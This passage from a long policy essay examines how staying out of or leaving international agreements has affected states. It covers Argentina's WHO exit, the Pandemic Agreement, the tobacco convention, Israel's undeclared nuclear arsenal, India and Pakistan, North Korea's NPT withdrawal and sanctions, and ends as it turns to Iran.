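Only Argentina has followed the United States out of WHO. It announced its exit two weeks after Trump's notice. Its president, Javier Milei, is a close ally of Trump and shared his complaints about WHO's handling of the pandemic. Tedros advised members not to accept Argentina's withdrawal, but the Executive Board backed a proposal from Argentina and Israel to recognise the withdrawal from 17 March 2026, according to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* (2026).

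The Assembly only took note of Argentina's withdrawal letter, a compromise between Paraguay, which wanted it to recognise the exit, and a group led by Norway, which did not. *Making Argentina Less Safe* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) describes this as formal acknowledgement of the withdrawal. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) takes the opposite view, which fits the wording better. Recognition would have shown every other member that it could leave just by sending a letter. Israel told the Board in February that it too faced public calls to leave, but it has stayed.

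### The Pandemic Agreement

The Assembly adopted a new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025, four months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal. The vote was 124 to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States, the WHO's largest donor, did not take part, and the other members completed the three-year negotiations without it.

The agreement is still not in force. It needs 60 ratifications, and it cannot open for signature until members agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Members had aimed to adopt the annex in May 2026 but were still negotiating in September, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). In the main, long-running dispute, poorer countries want guaranteed access to vaccines in return for sharing virus samples, while countries with large drug industries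 want to limit what companies must give up. American participation might have made this dispute harder to settle, since the United States has the largest drug industry.

The annex could also affect companies in countries that have not joined the agreement. Under the agreement, manufacturers that join the sharing system will sign contracts with WHO. In a pandemic, they will aim to make 20% of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation. An American company could sign such a contract to get early access to samples, even if the United States stayed out. Whether any will do so depends on terms that members have not agreed on.

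Governments that do join will face little pressure to comply. Negotiators removed the word "compliance" from the text, as Deol and colleagues point out, and parties need only report periodically on what they have done. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a separate declaration on pandemics with the support of 153 countries. The United States, Israel and Argentina opposed it, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026).

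### The tobacco convention, which the United States never joined

The exit from WHO is too recent to show up in health data. WHO's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, offers a longer record. The Assembly adopted it in 2003, and 181 countries had joined by 2019. It commits them to measures such as higher tobacco taxes, smoke-free public places, large health warnings and limits on advertising. The United States signed in May 2004 but has never become a party, because no president has sent the convention to the Senate.

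Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, tested whether the convention made the world smoke less. They used data from 71 countries that consume over 95% of the world's cigarettes, covering 1970 to 2015. Consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so the question was whether it fell faster after 2003. They answered it in two ways:

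- An interrupted time series extends the trend from before 2003 and checks whether the later figures depart from it. They applied this to the yearly change in consumption.
- A forecasting model learns how consumption before 2003 varied with each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. It then predicts consumption after 2003, for comparison with what people actually smoked.

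Neither method found that the worldwide decline in smoking had sped up. By 2008 people were smoking about 150 more cigarettes per adult per year than the model predicted, but only a gap of more than 364 would have fallen outside the model's 95% range. Measuring from 1999, when negotiations began, or from the year the convention became binding in each country did not change the result.

The world average combines opposite results for rich and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in rich countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the model predicted, while those in poorer countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing to poorer countries as rules tightened in rich ones. If so, the convention may have shifted some smoking to poorer countries instead of preventing it. Another explanation is that rising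 incomes made cigarettes more affordable in Asia.

This approach has an advantage over comparing parties with non-parties because world consumption includes any effect the convention had on countries outside it. But anything else that changed around 2003 could hide a real effect or create a false one. Many national studies show that the tobacco policies work where governments carry them out. It is still unclear whether the treaty led governments to adopt more of them than they would have anyway.

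The American results look much like those of most parties. The time series shows no significant break in 2003. It estimates that the yearly change in US consumption shifted upwards by 23 cigarettes per adult, but the 95% confidence interval, from 44 fewer to 89 more, is too wide to rule out a moderate change in either direction. In the forecasting model, people in the United States and Canada together smoked less than predicted, as in other rich countries. Since the United States never joined the convention, at least part of the fall in rich countries cannot have come from joining it.

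National surveys support the same conclusion. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 22% in 2003 and 11% in 2023, so the rate fell by roughly half a percentage point a year both before and after the convention. Canada, which is culturally and economically similar, ratified in 2004, and its smoking rate fell from about 21% in 2003 to 11% in 2022. The two countries' surveys cover slightly different ages, but any benefit Canada got from being a party is too small to see in these figures.

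American policy did differ in some ways. In 2009 the United States used ordinary domestic laws to raise its federal cigarette tax from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack and to give its drug regulator power over tobacco. But lawsuits by tobacco companies have held up picture warnings on cigarette packs since 2011, while most parties to the treaty now require them. Being a party might have strengthened the government's case for the warnings, though the companies' main objection is that they violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech, which a treaty cannot override.

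## Israel's nuclear programme outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Israel assembled its first nuclear devices in 1967, a year before the NPT opened for signature, so the treaty cannot have influenced its decision to build them. It could only have affected what Israel did afterwards. Israel has never declared its weapons or openly tested one, and it may have built fewer than it could have. The United States did not want Israel to declare or openly test its weapons, and it had started pressing Israel about its nuclear programme before the treaty existed.

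### How Israel got the bomb before there was a treaty

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, began looking for a way to get nuclear weapons in 1955 and gave the job to Shimon Peres, a defence official. Israel asked the United States for a reactor, but in September 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission said it would insist on strict safeguards, because the reactor could produce plutonium. Israel then dropped the request (Cohen and Burr, 2015, *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*).

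France agreed in 1957 to help build a large reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Norway sold Israel the heavy water that this type of reactor needs. The United States supplied only a small research reactor at Soreq, which helped conceal the bigger project. The IAEA has applied safeguards at Soreq since the mid-1960s but has never applied them at Dimona.

Israel had another supplier, France, so American conditions did not stop its nuclear programme. The NPT later required its parties to attach safeguards to nuclear exports, but that rule would not have bound France, which did not join until 1992.

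American diplomats first heard about the reactor in the summer of 1960. When one of them asked about the building site during a helicopter tour that September, their Israeli host said it was a textile plant. Cohen and Burr think that if Washington had found out a year or two earlier, pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project.

President Kennedy insisted on regular inspections of Dimona. In July 1963 he warned Israel's new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support "could be seriously jeopardized" if the United States could not get reliable information about the site, according to the National Security Archive. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) reports eight visits by American scientists between 1961 and 1969, while the Jewish Virtual Library reports nine.

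None of these teams found the most important part of the site, a six-storey underground plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. Israeli staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. They walled off the lift to the plant, according to a 2024 Israeli documentary described in CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026). Israel finished the plant by 1965 and was producing weapons-grade plutonium by 1966. In April 1967 the American team reported that no such plant existed or was under construction. About a month later, as war with its Arab neighbours approached, Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices.

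A US intelligence report warned in December 1960 that Dimona would include a separation plant, but later reports treated the question as open. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) recounts that in February 1967 Israeli sources told the American embassy that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The US visits to Dimona lacked political backing. Members of the 1969 team complained that their own government did not want a real inspection in which they could ask the obvious questions.

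### The bargain that replaced a signature

In November 1968 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, negotiated the sale of F-4 Phantom jets to Israel and tried, but failed, to make Israel sign the NPT as part of the deal. Israel offered only the promise it had been making since 1965, that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, took this to rule out a test or a public announcement, while Warnke thought it ruled out having all the parts of a weapon. The two governments completed the sale, each keeping its own interpretation, according to Burr and Cohen (2014), in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program is*.

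Within weeks of taking office in January 1969, President Nixon decided to ratify the NPT but told officials not to press other countries to join. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to press Israel anyway, and that spring the government carried out a secret review. The departments agreed that Israel should sign the treaty and stop its weapons work, but disagreed about how hard to push, and above all about whether to withhold the Phantom jets. Laird's deputy, David Packard, warned that doing nothing "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

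Nixon would not use the jets as leverage. Cancelling the sale would have been politically disastrous at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*. On 29 July Packard and Elliot Richardson, a senior State Department official, asked Rabin what Israel meant by "introduce" and whether it would sign the NPT. They could not threaten to cancel the sale, and Rabin did not answer.

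Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, discussed the matter alone on 26 September 1969. Historians have found no record of what they agreed and infer it from later documents. Meir apparently promised that Israel would not test a weapon, declare that it had one or otherwise make its programme visible. In return, the United States stopped pressing. On 23 February 1970, Rabin told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that in light of this conversation Israel "has no intention to sign the NPT", according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006).

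The White House also ended the visits to Dimona, but it did not tell junior officials, one of whom was still trying to arrange a visit that June. By 1975 US intelligence was convinced that Israel had nuclear weapons, but the State Department would not tell Congress so. The understanding has lasted 57 years, although no court could enforce it and neither government has published its terms.

### Why Israel stays out

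Little more than a decade after the Holocaust, Israel's founders were planning to acquire nuclear weapons because they feared that the country's neighbours would destroy it. Ernst David Bergmann, the first head of Israel's atomic energy commission, said a bomb would ensure that Jews were never again led like lambs to the slaughter (quoted in Antena 3's *În timp ce Israelul țintește programul nuclear al Iranului*). Unlike Japan and NATO's members, Israel has no formal promise that the United States would defend it with American nuclear weapons, and it would have to give up its own to join the NPT.

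Israeli governments also argue that the treaty does not work in the Middle East, where four of its parties secretly pursued nuclear weapons. Israel's official policy is to discuss making the region free of nuclear weapons only after its neighbours have recognised it and there is a lasting peace. That condition is far from being met, so the policy commits Israel to very little.

Israel gets some of the treaty's benefits without joining. Egypt, its most powerful Arab neighbour, has been a party since 1981, which commits it not to build nuclear weapons. A government gains little by joining if it expects its neighbours to remain in the treaty whether or not it does.

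### What staying out has cost

Israel's clearest disadvantage from staying outside the treaty is in civil nuclear power. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, has generally required buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. Israel will not do this at Dimona, and it has no nuclear power station. In 2007 it asked the group to consider rules that would let some non-parties buy reactors, without success.

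This has probably not hurt Israel much. It found large gas fields off its coast in 2009 and 2010, and after the 2011 accident at Fukushima its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he did not expect to pursue nuclear power in the coming years.

Israel's Dimona reactor has run for more than 20 years beyond its design life of about 40, and Israel may struggle to buy a replacement because it is outside the treaty, according to The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026). Any seller that belonged to the NPT would have to insist on safeguards, so Israel could not use the new reactor to make plutonium for weapons. Officials reportedly want to keep the Dimona reactor running until 2040.

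Diplomatic pressure has harmed Israel less. In 2009 the IAEA's General Conference voted 49 to 45 to call on Israel to join the NPT and open all its nuclear sites to inspection. Israel ignored the non-binding resolution. The conference rejected a similar resolution in 2010 by 51 to 46 and another in 2015 by 61 to 43, after the United States and its allies lobbied against them.

The dispute over Israel at NPT conferences has done more damage to the treaty's parties than to Israel. In 1995 Arab governments accepted the treaty's permanent extension partly because the conference also called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The 2010 conference agreed to hold talks on this in 2012. Israel replied that, as a non-party, it was not bound by the conference's decisions, and the talks never took place. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan that set a deadline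 for the talks, and the conference, where Israel had no vote, ended without an agreed document.

### What Israel has not done

Israel has kept its promise not to declare its weapons, apart from some slips. In a 2006 interview on German television, its prime minister, Ehud Olmert, listed Israel among the countries with nuclear weapons. Israeli newspapers can discuss the arsenal if they cite foreign sources. When the news site ynet covered new American estimates in November 2026, the censor had approved the details, according to ynet's *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה*.

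Whether Israel has tested a weapon is less certain. On 22 September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash of light far south of Africa, of the kind a nuclear explosion makes. Dilawar recounts in *The Progressive* that US intelligence agencies believed Israel had tested a weapon with South African help, but that a panel appointed by President Carter rejected this. If it was a test, Israel went to great lengths to hide it.

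The size of the arsenal is the weakest evidence of restraint. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Nuclear Notebook for November 2026, Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle estimate that Israel has about 90 warheads, the same as in 2021. They cite another group's estimate that by early 2025 Israel had between 800 and 1,000 kg of plutonium, enough in theory for 160 to 250 weapons. At the implied 4 to 5 kg per weapon, 90 warheads would need only 360 to 450 kg.

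Israel could therefore probably build many more warheads. Israel National News' *Study* reports that Kristensen and Knight-Boyle give ordinary military reasons why it may not have done so. Israel probably keeps some plutonium in reserve, and it needs only as many warheads as its missiles and aircraft can carry and its war plans require. Their estimate of 90 warheads relies partly on counting those missiles and aircraft, so the gap between 90 and 250 is not independent evidence that Israel chose to limit its arsenal.

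Israel has not shown restraint in developing delivery systems. In October 1969 Rabin told the Americans that Israel would not deploy strategic missiles until 1972. It now has up to 50 Jericho missiles, some of which can fly more than 4,000 km, and six submarines that may be able to carry nuclear weapons.

### Two American laws and how Israel avoided them

US law gives Israel a strong reason not to test a nuclear weapon. The Symington amendment of 1976 bars American economic and military aid to countries that trade in equipment for enriching uranium without full safeguards. The Glenn amendment of 1977 does the same for equipment that separates plutonium, and also bars aid to any country that explodes a nuclear device, unless the NPT recognises that country as a nuclear-weapon state. Congress thus used the treaty's categories in a law that can punish states that never joined.

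Israel has avoided both laws for these reasons:

- The rules on equipment cover only transfers since August 1977, and France supplied the Dimona plant years earlier.
- The sanctions follow only if the president formally determines that a country has done something the laws forbid. No president has made that determination about Israel.
- Neither amendment punishes a country simply for having nuclear weapons. A test is what would matter, and Israel has never admitted to one.

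The 1979 flash came two years after the Glenn amendment. If Carter had concluded that Israel was responsible, he would have had to cut off aid or openly waive the law, months after he had brokered peace between Israel and Egypt. The White House therefore had a motive to prefer the panel's conclusion, though this does not show that the panel was wrong.

Washington benefits from silence about the arsenal for the same reason. Official acknowledgement might lead to sanctions or an arms embargo, CNN reports, and would undermine American arguments against other countries' weapons programmes.

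On 4 May 2026, while the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, 30 Democratic members of Congress asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to end this silence. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Joaquin Castro (2026), they asked what weapons Israel has, what might lead it to use them, and which rules stop American officials from discussing them. In March, Thomas DiNanno, the official in charge of arms control, had told Castro that he could not answer a question about Israel's capabilities. The members offered to change the law if acknowledging the weapons would trigger sanctions.

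The State Department referred them to the Israeli government. On 3 June Rubio told a House committee that "most of the world assesses that they do" have nuclear weapons, but said a fuller answer belonged in a classified setting. Rubio also called Israel's refusal to acknowledge the programme a longstanding "feature of our foreign policy" (Aydogan, 2026, *Rubio dodges Israel nuclear question, pushes for 'classified' setting*). His remarks were unusually frank for an American official, but they did not change the policy.

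### India and Pakistan tested openly

India and Pakistan never joined the NPT either. India exploded what it called a peaceful device in 1974, then tested weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. President Clinton offered Pakistan aid and fighter jets if it did not test, but Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May.

Clinton applied the Glenn amendment to both India and Pakistan. It ended most aid, arms sales and government credit, and required the United States to oppose loans to them from the World Bank and similar lenders. Pakistan, which was short of foreign currency, suffered much more than India.

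But the sanctions soon weakened. In July 1998 Congress exempted farm exports, as American wheat growers wanted to keep selling to Pakistan, and later that year it let the president waive most of the rest. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Neither India nor Pakistan had given up any weapons or joined the treaty.

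India then won most of the civil nuclear trade that the NPT offers its parties. In 2005 President Bush agreed to seek an exemption for it, and in 2006 Congress changed American law through the Hyde Act. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that a buyer must put all its facilities under safeguards. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to the IAEA, tighten its export controls and continue its voluntary halt to testing. It kept its weapons and left the other eight reactors outside safeguards. Critics pointed out that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs.

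| | Israel | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open nuclear tests | None | 1974 and 1998 | 1998 |
| US aid cut off over its programme | Never | 1998 to 2001 | 1979 to 1981 and 1990 to 2001 |
| Civil nuclear imports today | Very limited | Allowed for reactors under safeguards | Reactors from China, under safeguards |
| What it gave in return | Silence and no open test | Inspections at 14 reactors, export controls and a halt to testing | Inspections at the imported reactors |

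The exemption brought more of India's reactors under inspection than decades of demands that it join the treaty. It also made membership look less worthwhile, because countries such as Brazil and South Africa had given up their nuclear weapons ambitions partly to get access to civilian nuclear trade, and India got it without doing so. Pakistan asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group for the same terms and the group refused, but China has sold it reactors anyway, arguing at first that it had promised them before joining the group in 2004.

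### Did the treaty restrain Israel, or did the United States?

Israel's restraint could come from a shared belief, which the NPT strengthened, that respectable states do not build nuclear weapons, or from a bargain with the United States, which supplies its arms. The bargain explains more, because Israel has done what Nixon asked and not what the treaty requires. The NPT forbids nearly all states to have nuclear weapons, whether or not they announce them. A government that took the shared belief seriously might have stopped at the ability to build a bomb, but Israel built bombs and kept quiet about them.

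The timing also suggests that Israel was restrained by its bargain with the United States more than by the treaty. Israel promised not to introduce nuclear weapons three years before the treaty opened for signature, and Kennedy forced it to accept regular visits two years before that. India and Pakistan faced the same norm as Israel and tested anyway. By 1998 India did not depend on American arms and Pakistan had already lost most of its American aid, so both had less to lose than Israel. But each also had a neighbouring rival that was testing or might soon test, and Israel did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of American support.

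The treaty still had some influence on the bargain. In October 1969 Kissinger wanted a private assurance that Israel was a "non-nuclear weapons State", so that it would "accept privately the key obligation of the NPT". Israel probably already had the bomb, so the words did little to restrain it, but they gave Nixon a reason to stop pressing Israel, one he could defend in the treaty's own terms. Kissinger also thought that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". An announced Israeli bomb might also have discouraged countries such as West Germany and Japan from signing the treaty, which they had not yet done. The NPT therefore probably made Israel's silence more valuable to the United States, and may have made Washington more willing to reward that silence.

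Israel might have kept quiet about its nuclear weapons even without the treaty or American pressure. A declaration could push other countries in the region to seek their own weapons, as the nuclear strategist Matthew Kroenig told CNN, and Israel would be the first to suffer. Israelis who want to change the policy base their case mainly on deterrence. A June 2026 article from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, urged the next government to move from ambiguity to "selective nuclear disclosure" because of threats from Iran and armed groups.

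The bargain may soon have to hold without American aid, which is worth nearly $4 billion a year. In November 2026 Trump said the United States might end the aid at the end of the year because Israel no longer needed it. Israel would then have less to lose by testing or declaring its weapons. But it would still depend on American jets and spare parts, which the Glenn amendment would also cut off after a nuclear test. Israel's continued silence would therefore not show that American pressure had never mattered.

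## North Korea's nuclear programme after leaving the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT, secretly broke it and then announced that it was leaving, so its conduct inside and outside the treaty can be compared, unlike Israel's. The comparison does not show what leaving changed, because North Korea was working towards a bomb well before it left. A separate deal with the United States restrained it more than the treaty did.

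### A party without inspections

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 under pressure from the Soviet Union, according to 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026). The Soviet Union had offered it nuclear power stations in return. A new party has 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but North Korea took more than six years. The IAEA first sent it the wrong form, and then the government refused to sign while the United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea. By the time the agreement entered into force in April 1992, a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, had been running for six years. It could make up to about 6 kg of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

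North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used fuel, all of it in 1990. Inspectors checked this by wiping surfaces in the laboratory and analysing the dust. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the separation took place. The results indicated at least three separations between 1989 and 1991. The inspectors could not work out how much plutonium was missing, but US intelligence thought there might be enough for one or two bombs.

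In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two North Korean sites that looked like hidden nuclear waste stores in American satellite photographs. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

Membership had not stopped North Korea from separating plutonium, but it did give inspectors the access that exposed the false declaration.

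### The 1994 deal

In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 used fuel rods from the reactor without letting inspectors make the measurements that would have revealed its history. It left the IAEA in June. President Clinton's government drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon, and South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, pleaded with Clinton not to. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and got talks going again. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, on these terms:

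- North Korea froze the reactor and the plant that separated plutonium, and stopped building two much larger reactors.
- It kept the 8,000 rods in sealed containers under IAEA monitoring, and it stayed in the NPT.
- The United States undertook to arrange two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready.
- North Korea had to let the IAEA resolve the plutonium question before key parts for the new reactors arrived.

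Both sides fell behind on their commitments. The oil often came late, and builders did not pour the concrete for the first reactor until August 2002. In the late 1990s North Korea secretly bought centrifuges from A. Q. Khan's network to enrich uranium. In October 2002 American officials confronted it with evidence of the enrichment programme, and the deal collapsed within three months.

### What the deal delayed

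The freeze lasted about eight years, from late 1994 to the end of 2002. A rough estimate of the plutonium it held back, at 5 kg per bomb, looks like this:

| Source | Plutonium | Bombs | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8,000 rods | 25–30 kg | 5–6 | North Korea said it had separated the plutonium by mid-2003 |
| The small reactor, had it run for eight more years | Up to about 48 kg | Up to 9 | Never produced |
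| The two larger reactors | About 275 kg a year once finished, according to a CIA estimate of 2002 | About 55 a year | Never finished |

The freeze therefore delayed the first five or six bombs by more than eight years and prevented perhaps nine more. The American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker estimated in 2021 that North Korea had 25–48 kg of plutonium, so the freeze may have kept the small reactor from producing as much plutonium as the country has today.

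The larger reactors could have mattered far more, but North Korea probably would not have finished them on schedule. Its economy collapsed in the mid-1990s, and a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people. By the time the freeze ended, the half-built reactors had decayed beyond repair.

The secret enrichment work reduces the value of the deal, though probably not by much over those eight years. Nobody has shown that North Korea made weapons-grade uranium before 2003, and it first showed foreigners a working enrichment plant in November 2010, when Hecker saw about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon. But enrichment gave it a second way to make a bomb, which the freeze did not cover and which is easier to hide than a reactor. 38 North similarly argues that the deal curbed plutonium production while it lasted but did not remove the threat.

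It is harder to say how much of the delay was due to the NPT. The safeguards dispute led to the crisis that produced the deal, but North Korea froze its reactor in exchange for oil, new reactors and better relations with the United States, none of which the treaty offered. Before the deal, it had been breaking the treaty.

### Leaving on one day's notice

North Korea removed the IAEA's seals in December 2002 and expelled the inspectors at the end of the month. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, saying that only one day of its 1993 withdrawal notice remained. It had already ended the inspections, so leaving the treaty was not what allowed it to end them. Within months it had restarted the reactor and begun separating plutonium from the stored fuel rods.

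In September 2005, during talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the treaty. It tested its first device on 9 October 2006 and five more by September 2017.

### Why nobody has settled whether it left

Under Article X, the NPT's withdrawal clause, a departing state itself "decides" whether extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The events must relate to the treaty's subject, but the treaty does not let anyone else overrule the decision.

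North Korea's exit raises several legal problems:

- Notice: the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal, but does not mention pausing one. If the 1993 suspension cancelled the notice, North Korea had to start the three months again and could not leave before 10 April 2003. A notice period also exists to give other governments time to respond, and one day's warning after almost ten years defeats that purpose.
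- Reasons: in 2003 North Korea complained of American threats and the IAEA's demands. The threats were real enough, since President Bush had named it as part of an "axis of evil". But the IAEA was making demands because North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement, and many governments do not accept that a state can use the consequences of its own breach as a reason to leave.
- Recipients: some lawyers doubt that it properly notified every other party, as Article X requires.

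The strongest argument that North Korea did leave the treaty is that it has never reversed its decision. Even if its notice in January 2003 was defective, three months passed and North Korea continued to say that it had left.

The other parties have avoided deciding whether North Korea is still a member of the treaty. At a meeting in 2003 the chairman kept the country's nameplate, so that it was neither on the table nor formally removed, and later chairmen have done much the same. If the parties declared that North Korea had left, they would be accepting that a state can break the treaty, withdraw and have no further obligations under it, while declaring it still a party would give a state with an open nuclear arsenal a seat at conferences that decide by consensus. The treaty has three depositaries, the United States, Russia and Britain, so no single official could settle the matter by recording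 an exit.

Even specialists are confused about whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty. RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) counts 191 adherents, a total that includes North Korea, but also says that North Korea is not one of them. Official wording is generally compatible with either view. In September 2026 the EU (2026) told the IAEA's board that North Korea "must return to compliance with the NPT", which could mean obeying the treaty or rejoining it. The Security Council's order to disarm applies whether or not North Korea is still a party.

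### Sanctions and trade

| Nuclear test | UN sanctions that followed |
|---|---|
| October 2006 | Ban on trade in major weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods for North Korea |
| May 2009 | Ban on nearly all arms exports, more cargo inspections, a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions |
| February 2013 | Limits on banking and on moving large sums of cash |
| January 2016 | Partial ban on exports of coal and iron |
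| September 2016 | Cap on coal exports of about $400 million a year |
| September 2017 | Ban on textile exports and caps on fuel imports, tightened that December after a missile test |

The Council had already banned coal, iron and seafood exports outright in August 2017, after two long-range missile tests.

The early sanctions had no visible effect on total trade. South Korea's trade agency estimates that the North's exports rose from about $0.9 billion in 2006 to $3.2 billion in 2013, mainly because China was buying its coal and other minerals. But the later sanctions, in 2016 and 2017, covered most of what the country sold abroad. Exports fell from $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $0.24 billion in 2018, a drop of more than 90%. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018. Trade fell further in 2020 and 2021, but North Korea had closed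 its borders against COVID-19, so those years are weak evidence of the sanctions' effect.

The lost exports came to about $2.6 billion a year, or roughly 8% of national income. The true loss was smaller, partly because official trade figures miss smuggling. That loss is still a rough minimum for what the weapons were worth to the government, because it could have regained much of the trade by giving them up.

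Sanctions therefore made the programme more expensive for North Korea but did not stop it. They may also have led to some restraint. North Korea has not carried out a nuclear test since September 2017, and at a summit in Hanoi in 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon if the main sanctions of 2016 and 2017 ended. President Trump refused, and the talks failed. Kim's offer strongly suggests that the sanctions were hurting North Korea. But the 2017 test was so powerful that North Korea may have learned all it needed from testing, and it kept producing nuclear material throughout the talks.

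The treaty probably helped make the sanctions possible. When India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the Security Council condemned them but imposed no sanctions. They had never joined the NPT, whereas North Korea had joined and cheated. India and Pakistan were also larger and had more diplomatic support, so the treaty is only part of the explanation.

### Evasion and the end of the UN panel

North Korea got around the limits by transferring oil and coal between ships at sea, sending workers abroad and stealing cryptocurrency. The UN's panel of experts reported in March 2024 that it was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, together worth about $3 billion. That is more than the country earned from exports in 2016.

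That same month Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which ended on 30 April 2024. The sanctions stayed in force because the Council had imposed them without an end date. Lifting them takes a new resolution, which the United States can veto. But the panel's mandate needed a new vote every year, so any one permanent member could end it with a veto.

Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024. It publishes reports but has no UN mandate, so other countries have no duty to cooperate with it. Russia and China do not take part. Its first report, in May 2025, found that Russia had sent North Korea over a million barrels of refined oil in 2024, at least twice the yearly limit. North Korea had sent Russia millions of artillery shells and more than 11,000 soldiers for the war in Ukraine.

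Russia and North Korea also signed a strategic partnership treaty in 2024 that refers to cooperation on nuclear energy. The EU complains that Russian officials now call North Korea's disarmament a "closed issue", although Russia voted for the resolutions that require it. China also seems to have lost interest in disarmament. When Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in 2026, neither government's official media mentioned denuclearisation, according to Space War's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026). South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy grew by 3.7% in 2024. Sanctions now cost North Korea less than they did in 2018, though the rules have hardly changed.

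### The arsenal in 2026

In April 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, put North Korea's arsenal at "a few dozen warheads", Euronews reported. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 warheads and enough nuclear material for up to 40 more. The main uncertainty is the size of its uranium stock. South Korea's unification minister said in September 2025 that the North might have up to 2,000 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 80 bombs at 25 kg each. Hecker and colleagues had put the stock at less than 1,000 kg at the end of 2020.

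North Korea's nuclear stockpile is growing. According to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026), an IAEA report of 28 August 2026 identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges). The plant Hecker saw in 2010 had six cascades, and he thought it could make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year if North Korea reconfigured it. If the new cascades are similar, 28 of them could make about 190 kg a year, enough for seven bombs. This is only a guess, because the new centrifuges may well be better.

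The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009. It identified the new plant by comparing satellite images with photographs that state media published after Kim visited in June, so its monitoring partly depends on what the country chooses to show. It also found signs that an annex to another enrichment site, Kangson, began operating in January.

On 17 September 2026 the IAEA's members voted 103 to 6, with 14 abstentions, to call on North Korea to halt all such work, with Russia and China voting against (CNA's *IAEA members raise 'concern' over North Korea nuclear expansion*). The resolution reaffirmed that North Korea cannot be a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister, replied that the country would never "mortgage our sovereignty and right to security" (The Korea Times' *N. Korea rejects IAEA resolution, vows to maintain nuclear force* (2026)). The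 foreign ministry called the resolution illegal because North Korea is not a member of the IAEA, and said that the country's "supreme law" makes its nuclear status irreversible (Le Courrier du Vietnam's *La RPDC rejette la condamnation de son programme nucléaire par l’AIEA* (2026)). The constitution has included that status since 2023.

### Iran, a party that was attacked

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970. It broke its safeguards agreement by hiding enrichment work, then accepted strict limits and inspections in a 2015 deal with six world powers. President Trump left that deal in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons. That would be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment.

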